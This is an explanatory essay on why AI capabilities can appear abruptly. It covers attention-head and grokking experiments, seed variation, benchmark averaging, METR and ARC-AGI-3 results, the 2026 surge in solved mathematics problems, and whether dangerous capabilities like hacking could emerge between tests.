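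Researchers also tend to look at a cluster's examples before naming it, and people can find a theme in almost any ten examples. This isn't a problem for addition, because the sums determine which digits receive a carry. In the English experiment, a fixed rule gave each cluster a first label based on the parts of speech of its tokens and the three tokens before each one. Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the label by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre.

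In a stricter test, someone who hasn't seen the curves would use the refined description to predict which new tokens will change together. Researchers should also check how often random groups of tokens get a simple label, since the rule lets a group qualify at any of four positions. Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither test. Even a successful prediction would show only that the tokens improve together. To find out what makes them improve, researchers have to intervene in the network.

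## What changes inside a network when a capability appears

Many experiments on the causes of sudden gains focus on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. These weights are called the head's attention pattern.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Each of their four tasks was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the model read a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. The other three tasks were to finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered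 list, and work out that a sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary".

Each onset is dated to the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's most probable one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million solved the copying task within 143,000 training steps, but some of the smaller models did not. Onsets varied widely between seeds of the same model size, and came earlier on average in larger models. The right token's probability stayed very low until the onset, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the sudden onset wasn't just an effect of counting only the top-ranked token.

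The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens of text. A rise that ended at step 5,000 could have taken up to 20% of the training so far, while one that ended at step 100,000 took at most 1%, so the late onsets are much better evidence of abrupt learning than the early ones.

Onsets also differed between prompts that tested the same skill, so Baherwani's team used single prompts. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of such prompts would average over their onsets and rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. This averaging may explain why other researchers have found less variation between seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across training runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

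### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

To test whether attention caused the jumps, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one before it. They recorded every head's attention pattern at the later checkpoint, then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time with its later one and leaving the weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. When they replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the capability, and it gained less when they replaced fewer.

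The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to use the right information once its heads attended to that information. In the copying task, two of the important heads spread their attention roughly evenly at one checkpoint. By the next, one had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy.

The test is weaker evidence about what else had changed. An attention pattern that puts most of its weight on the token to copy almost supplies the answer, and the later network may have needed many other changes to produce that pattern. Baherwani's team also excluded heads that were shifting their attention to the first token of the prompt, although many of these had large effects in early checkpoints. They chose and tested the 16 heads on the same prompt. When they compared two copying prompts in seven of the largest models, the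 two sets of 16 shared an average of about six heads, compared with one or two expected by chance, though in one model they shared only two.

The team also trained networks on artificial tasks where the right attention pattern was known. In one task, a network read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new bits, each the parity of three particular input bits. The average loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. At the drop they examined most closely, the loss on a single output bit fell to zero while two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant inputs. When the researchers biased every head towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned almost immediately.

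Adding heads sped up learning on these tasks. Baherwani's team suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a network with more heads is more likely to find one early. That could explain why the capabilities appear earlier in larger Pythia models, but those models also have other advantages, and adding layers slowed learning on the 16-bit task. All four Pythia tasks are simple, and we don't yet know whether more complex capabilities appear in the same way.

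### When runs of the same size split into two groups

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides the closest match in AI to the problem of averaging over animals. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group, with few in between.

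Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so a jump in their curve may mean that one run landed in the low group and the next in the high group. On a similar counting task, some seeds produced a sharp jump across sizes and others a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily across four successive sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. With one run per size, 54% of the curves would still show a single clean jump from failure to success, and 39% would drop from success to failure at least once.

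In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the mean rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and the average score among them also changed gradually, except when the networks went from two layers to three and highly successful runs first appeared. This suggests that the task requires a minimum size. Most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger than that, so a researcher who did only one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum.

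A mean over runs can also be far from the score of every run. In another experiment, 80 networks at each size learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives correct English. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, both sizes would have had a mean of about 70%, though no six-layer network would have scored near that. The three-layer result also contradicts the team's claim that each model firmly either knows a concept or doesn't.

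A drop in the share of successful runs can make a larger model look worse. In the counting task, the mean score fell and then rose as the networks became wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at or above chance, which is 25%. The copies near zero had not learned the answer format, so the split reflects format-following more than knowledge. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters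 scored around chance or better.

The 80 copies also fell into two groups when measured by their loss on the exam answers, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't create the split. Their training losses, however, formed a single smooth cluster, and anyone who looked only at those would have had no reason to suspect that the copies differed so much on the exam.

These results compare networks at the end of training, so they don't show how abruptly any network learned. A network that failed might have succeeded with more training. The team trained the addition networks until they had mastered adding numbers of the lengths they practised on, which makes later success less likely but doesn't rule it out.

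### Progress during a plateau

A flat curve followed by a jump could mean that the network learned nothing useful until the jump, or that it was making progress that didn't yet affect its score. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) tested these explanations on parity tasks, where the error rate typically stays near 50% for most of training and then drops quickly.

If the network were searching at random, its chance of finding the relevant bits would be the same at every step, as in Bower's model of people learning pairs. Some runs would succeed almost immediately, and more would succeed at the start than at any later time. Barak's team ran a million trials, and none succeeded near the start. This rules out a search that needs only one lucky step, but not one that needs several in a row, because that would also rarely finish early.

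They also proved that training a simplified network steadily strengthens its connections to the input bits that determine the answer, even though its error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before it solves the task. In their experiments, runs with the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they trained on different examples, so much of the variation in when networks solved the task was settled before training began.

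Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured this kind of progress in a small transformer with a single attention head. The network read 16 numbers, copied the first, and then gave the sum of each neighbouring pair as a remainder after division by 17. The task itself determines which inputs the head should attend to, so they could calculate the share of attention that went to the right places:

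progress = Σ |A_ij| over the right pairs (i, j) / Σ |A_ij| over all pairs

Here A_ij is the attention that position i gives to position j. The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss hardly fell. The loss may have lagged partly because one of the two numbers alone provides almost no information about the remainder.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention weights on the right inputs by ten shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They also gave new networks some of the weights from a trained one. The plateau disappeared when they copied the attention weights but remained when they copied other layers. Slow progress in attention was therefore a cause of the plateau.

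Gopalani and Hu found less evidence of the same process in language models. During the plateau, the small network tended to repeat the same output, and its internal representations of different tokens became almost identical. Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, showed both signs. But they didn't track attention progress in those models, because ordinary text has no single right pattern to compare with.

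### When the internal change is sudden too

In some of the best-known cases, the internal change is also abrupt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model repeat earlier text. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a passage, then when "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to "leys" and makes it a more probable next token. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it.

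In transformers with at least two layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. Olsson's team measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The change was large enough to leave a small bump in the average loss. In the largest models, the transition lasted from about 1% to 2% of the way through the run, so it took up about half of the training up to that point.

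Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson's team changed the architecture so that each head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, then learned to use long contexts, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. The evidence for large models is mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at about the same time, and the checkpoints were too far apart to show whether the heads formed first.

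An abrupt change can also come from several attention heads that improve gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which several heads slowly developed the same behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A search for a single head that changed suddenly would have missed the cause.

Model size may matter less for induction heads than for the capabilities that Baherwani's team studied. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the timing of induction heads didn't depend on model size. In the Pythia experiments, even small models learned early to complete a word they had already seen.

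In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that an internal change preceded a change in behaviour. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, with three random seeds. In each run, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and the loss dropped steeply. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The changes also appeared in continuous scores.

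When Chen's team penalised attention between linked words during training, the models never showed the later jump in grammar. When the team rewarded this attention, it developed sooner, and grammar scores jumped before the attention had levelled off, so a moderate amount may be enough for the jump. But the models trained with the reward ended up worse overall, and suppressing the attention for only the first 3,000 steps improved models for a while afterwards. This attention seems to compete with other useful ways of predicting missing words.

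### Sudden generalisation after the training loss has fallen

In all these cases, the loss on the training task eventually fell. In grokking, by contrast, that loss falls long before the network does well on new examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a small transformer that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. The researchers trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

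Researchers studied the finished network and worked out its method. It represented each number as angles on several circles and added the angles, much like adding hours on a clock face. Each circle corresponded to a frequency, which set how many times the numbers 0 to 112 went around it. The finished network relied on only five frequencies.

Nanda's team then went back to the earlier checkpoints and calculated two new losses. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that used the five frequencies. For the excluded loss, they removed those parts and tested the network on its training sums. These measures divided the training into three phases:

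| Passes through the training data | Loss on training sums | Loss on new sums | What the new losses showed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | Fell | Stayed high | The network memorised its training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stayed low | Stayed high | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, as the network built the general method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stayed low | Fell suddenly | Restricted loss kept falling, while the memorised answers disappeared |

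The network had therefore built most of the general method before it improved on new sums. Until then, its memorised answers interfered with that method. Similarly, the water spout's presence kept mice from showing that they could tell two tones apart. Weight decay, a steady pressure to keep the weights small, eventually removed the memorised part. Without it or a similar constraint, the network never generalised.

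Anyone monitoring a model has reason to distinguish grokking from a sudden fall in training loss. During grokking, the training loss is already low, so only a test on new examples can show the change. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the network received new examples at every step and had nothing to memorise, so the training loss showed the jump when it happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that grokking experiments differ from ordinary pre-training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. No study has shown that their numerical findings apply to large language models.

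### Which measures could researchers have chosen in advance?

Abrupt gains in performance can follow gradual changes inside a network, as the experiments on sums and grokking show. But a gradual change is easy to find afterwards, because each training step changes the weights only slightly, so some internal quantity always moves smoothly. One such quantity is the distance between the current weights and the final ones, which can't be used to predict a sudden gain because nobody knows the final weights until training ends.

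The internal measures in these studies depended on different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Study | Internal measure | How it changed | Could researchers have chosen it before the run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopalani and Hu | Share of attention on the right inputs | Gradually, before the loss fell | Yes, because the task determines the right inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention between grammatically linked words | Abruptly, before grammar scores rose | Yes, because linguists had already described the links |
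| Olsson and colleagues | Attention to the token that followed an earlier copy | Abruptly, along with the use of long contexts | Yes, because earlier work had found induction heads in small models |
| Nanda and colleagues | Loss with only the five final frequencies | Gradually, before the loss on new sums fell | No, because the frequencies came from the finished network |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Effect of attention patterns from the next checkpoint | Compared only across the jump | No, because the patterns came from after the jump |

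Nanda's team had a measure that didn't require knowing the five frequencies. It tracked how strongly the network concentrated on any few frequencies. But it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the network was already improving on new sums, so it would have given little warning. The team said they couldn't predict when a jump would come, even with their better measures.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective. For a stronger test, researchers would fix the measure and its warning level using runs from some seeds, then start runs from new seeds and record their predictions before any of the new runs improved. The measure should predict which runs will learn the task, and in what order, better than the number of training steps alone. Researchers could do this now for addition or induction heads. For a capability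 that no model has yet shown, they would have no finished network to study and would need to know in advance what computation the capability requires.

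## How sudden changes can sit beneath steady benchmark trends

People outside an AI company usually see only the benchmark scores of finished models, which come out a few months apart. Each score is an average over test items, and a capability index combines many such scores, so both can hide abrupt changes in performance on individual tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, with difficulties spaced evenly over 10 units of ability. A model of ability C solves a task of difficulty D with probability:

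P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)/s))

The scale s sets how gradually a task's success rate rises with ability. If s is 0.1, the rate goes from 10% to 90% as ability rises by 0.44 units, while the same increase in the benchmark average takes about 8 units. Only four or five tasks have success rates between 10% and 90% at any moment, and one task going from failure to success raises the average by one percentage point.

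If s is 1, each task's curve is ten times more gradual and takes 4.4 units to rise, but the average takes 8.9 units instead of 8. We can therefore infer very little from the average about how steep the individual curves are.

Gaps between releases can also make steady progress look sudden. If ability grows steadily by 5 units a year, each steep task goes from 10% to 90% in about a month, while the average takes 19 months. A company that releases a model every three months would miss the whole rise on about two-thirds of the tasks. Users would see the models go from nearly always failing those tasks to nearly always succeeding. Testing the checkpoints between releases would show whether such a jump came from sudden learning or from the gap between measurements. Testing the old and new models under identical conditions would at least rule out a change of setup.

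### What a time horizon assumes

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well models work on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. In January 2026, after another year of exponential growth in the horizon, METR released version 1.1, which has more tasks.

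METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. If h is the 50% horizon and b sets the steepness, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours has b equal to 1. Its curve predicts 90% success on 53-minute tasks and 10% on 72-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at eight hours could mean that the model solves every eight-hour task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the fitted curve can be shallow even if success on each task is all or nothing.

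Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. At that pace and with the same steepness, predicted success on eight-hour tasks would take more than two years to rise from 10% to 90%. A single eight-hour task could still go from failure to success between two releases without disturbing the trend.

METR has published one case in which a model evidently did much better on one family of tasks than its results on the rest would suggest. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them usually barely changes the 50% horizon. But when METR (2026) removed them for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%. The cause was the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate.

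The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that correcting for errors in them might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Such errors also flatten the fitted curve, because they make tasks with the same recorded length differ even more in true difficulty.

The series is least informative about the newest models. METR reported in February 2026 that the latest models had nearly exhausted even its enlarged set of tasks. By October, according to Metavert, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 without time horizons. Reviewers had also rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The steady trend therefore can't show whether there was a break in the second half of 2026, when the most striking single results appeared.

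### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research institute, builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks, using overlaps between the models tested on each to place them on a common scale. The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has its own logistic curve, so the expected score has the form:

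score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is the benchmark's steepness. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range of ability. But α describes a whole benchmark, so a shallow curve may come from tasks that models master gradually, or from tasks of widely varying difficulty that models master suddenly, as in the example of 100 tasks.

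The index also assumes that one general ability explains the scores. If a model makes a large gain on only one benchmark, the fit treats much of that gain as a deviation from the pattern. Even a simple average would dilute it. With 41 benchmarks of 100 tasks each, mastering one task would add 0.02 points to the average, and going from 0% to 100% on an entire benchmark would add 2.4.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect rapid accelerations in capability, for instance if AI begins to automate AI research. The index suits that purpose because such an acceleration should raise many scores together, but it is poor at detecting a single new skill.

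### High averages and unreliable items

The obvious remedy is to look at results for individual questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected these in *Humanity's First Exam* for questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly's team gave each question to 18 models, six times per model. They then estimated how often a model would get a question right on all four of four attempts, and how often it would do so for every question in a family, which requires 16 correct answers.

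| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on whole families.

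Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get all 16 attempts right on only 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. It answered about 97.5% of the questions correctly almost every time and about 2%, or 11 questions, wrongly almost every time, so its average of 97.8% doesn't describe its performance on a typical question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent. The share of questions it got right at least once in four attempts was 31 points higher than the share it got right all four times, so there were many questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

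A family of questions also doesn't test a single skill that a model either has or lacks. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three questions in only 11 of 324. A developer who tested only one of those three would have called the skill reliable.

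Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed, so their results don't show how often models fail easy questions in general. They also didn't follow any model through training, so the consistent failures could disappear gradually or suddenly in later models.

Changes in setup can also affect one kind of question far more than another. When Kelly's team reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

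Individual items can also move in opposite directions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's result on each of 120 public puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The model solved 114 at maximum effort and 109 at high effort, but the results differed on 11 puzzles, eight solved only at maximum effort and three only at high effort. Some of those differences may be luck, which is a reason to publish repeated attempts, as Kelly's team did.

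### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In its launch paper, ARC Prize reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

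Those two dates suggest a leap, but other models filled part of the gap:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score on the standard setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | by July | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% |

Even these gaps look larger than they were. The Decoder described Claude Opus 5 as raising the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, but noted that Anthropic's Fable models had reached about 20%. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at that setting and 62.7% at maximum effort, so its lead over Opus 5 would be 25 points rather than 33 if we compared settings with the same name.

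Which step looks largest also depends on the scale. The step from 0.4% to 7.8% is the smallest of the first three in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by 21, while the next two multiply them by about five and four. On a logistic scale like Epoch's, the largest of the three improvements therefore came while the score still looked negligible.

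The setup had a larger effect than most of the releases. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights.

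Later models gained more from a change of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on reasoning effort. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. Strands Agents used its own harness to get 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July.

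If a capability is what a model can do when properly set up, much of the ability to play these games was present by July, well before it appeared in the standard scores. A harness may contribute some of the ability, for example by giving the model tools, so 99.95% doesn't measure Opus 5 alone. But we can't use the rise in standard scores after July to tell when models became able to learn the games.

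It may instead show models getting better at working with a poor memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, which resembled algebra. Better notes could let a model sustain abilities that earlier models already had but couldn't use for long enough.

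The games amplify such a gain because a model that gets stuck on one level never reaches the next. In a six-level game, a model with the same chance of clearing each level it reaches will complete an average of 4% of the levels if that chance is 20%, 16% if it is 50%, and 49% if it is 80%. In one game OpenAI shows, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could retain its reasoning.

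ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. It also describes a "binary-like pattern" within games, in which a model that has understood the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This pattern resembles the concept experiments, where people guessed until they found the rule. But the model gains this understanding while playing, with its weights fixed, so the pattern doesn't show whether the ability to reach that understanding arose abruptly in training.

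A high score also doesn't require one decisive advance. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built from an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running on one graphics card without internet access. The system tested hypotheses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules to files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. The standard scores do show fast improvement under fixed conditions, but a change of setup explains the difference between 70.3% and 100%. The scores of finished models don't show whether there was a jump in learning.

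### The surge in solved mathematical problems

A count of solved open problems in mathematics doesn't depend on an evaluation harness, and nobody can inflate it by changing the marking scheme. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved in total from 1992 to 2025.

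The change looks even larger against an older baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that the time they stayed open fitted an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about one solution every year and a half. AI Impacts warns of several biases in its sample, and the two lists differ, but no plausible correction would explain the difference between one solution in 18 months and 32 in six months.

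The rate of solutions therefore changed abruptly, but the count doesn't show that the models' ability did. A model solves a problem once its ability passes a certain threshold, and many problems may have thresholds close together, so a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden jump in the count. Suppose the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and ability rises by a steady 1.9 units every six months. If ability starts 4.2 units below the average difficulty, the total solved at successive half-yearly checks would be 0, 1, 34 and 93.

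The intermediate results fit a rapid advance through increasingly hard problems better than a single leap. In August 2026, according to a comment at Understanding AI, three of the 50 open problems on FrontierMath's list had been solved, mostly less interesting ones. The same month, The Decoder reported that AI had solved none in the list's two hardest categories and had done much better in graph theory than in some other fields. OpenAI had just published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In October it released work on 372 problems, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

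Partial results reveal progress that the count omits. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a proof from OpenAI's October release that excluded zeros from the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Before that, mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. A count of solved problems would have shown no change in October and a full point in November. (The two proofs came from different companies, so they aren't successive scores of one model.)

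The surge also depended on how many problems the companies tried. When OpenAI announced its ten results, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. For the October results, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of those results as full solutions. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems at once, and a model with a modest success rate can produce hundreds of results in a season. Publishing them together makes the increase look even more sudden.

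A backlog of open problems can shrink just because people pay more attention to it. Quanta Magazine describes a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, where 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of them already had solutions that were years old, which someone then found or checked. The 100 most-discussed problems are less likely to have overlooked solutions, so extra attention explains little of djbinder's count.

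A single new trick is also an unlikely explanation. If AI had only become good at searching for counterexamples, the surge would consist mostly of counterexamples. By Leech and colleagues' count, they made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The gain was therefore broad, and a capability index should register a broad gain if its benchmarks contain problems hard enough to measure it.

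To measure how much the models themselves improved, researchers could give several successive models the same sample of these problems, with the same budget for each attempt, before any solutions were public. They can no longer fairly test models trained on the proofs with the 32 solved problems, but they could still test older models whose training ended before the summer of 2026, and record partial results as well as complete proofs. If those older models solved many of the problems at the October budget, the surge came largely from trying more problems. If they solved almost none, the models had improved greatly, and researchers would need checkpoints from the newer ones to find out how quickly.

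## Whether a dangerous capability could appear without warning

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The fear is that a model could acquire one of these between tests while its loss and benchmark scores improved as steadily as before.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific capabilities are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. In their main example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers warned that harmful capabilities might arrive in the same way.

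Much of the apparent suddenness again comes from the gaps between model sizes. The two largest GPT-3 models differ in size by a factor of 13, and the smaller one's 8% score was an early sign of the gain. When Google's models doubled in size, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13%, so the smaller model already had some of the ability. Still, a developer may make a leap this large from one model to the next, and that leap matters to the developer even if the curve in between is smooth.

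Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. In their example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from a new way of using the models, so a capability can also surprise people after training has ended.

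The argument for a dangerous surprise has four premises:

1. A steady average can hide a jump in one of its parts.
2. The dangerous capability is such a part.
3. Its precursors, meaning simpler abilities or partial successes that come before it, give no usable signal.
4. Testing is too rare or too broad to catch it.

The first premise follows from arithmetic, since one task in a hundred can change a benchmark score by at most one point, and a rare skill changes the loss by far less. Whether the other three are true depends on the capability and on how people test for it. If any of them were false, developers would get some warning.

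### Is hacking a separate skill?

Ganguli and colleagues treated any specific task as a tiny part of what a model can output. But attacking a computer network draws on programming, planning and finding faults in code, which companies deliberately train and measure. If a model gets better at hacking mainly because it improves at these skills, its scores on broad measures should rise too.

The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The removal therefore eliminated 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Some attack material may have remained, but the other five-sixths most likely came from general improvement in programming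 and reasoning.

The filtered model remained a capable attacker when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Models have also improved at similar rates in hacking and ordinary software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking ability with time horizons like METR's. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the 80% horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data.

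Hacking as a whole doesn't look like a small, separate part of what models learn. That description is more plausible for narrower abilities, such as exploiting one rare kind of fault or completing one difficult laboratory step. It may also fit a complete attack, which succeeds only when a model can do every part of it.

### Sudden gains and widely spaced tests

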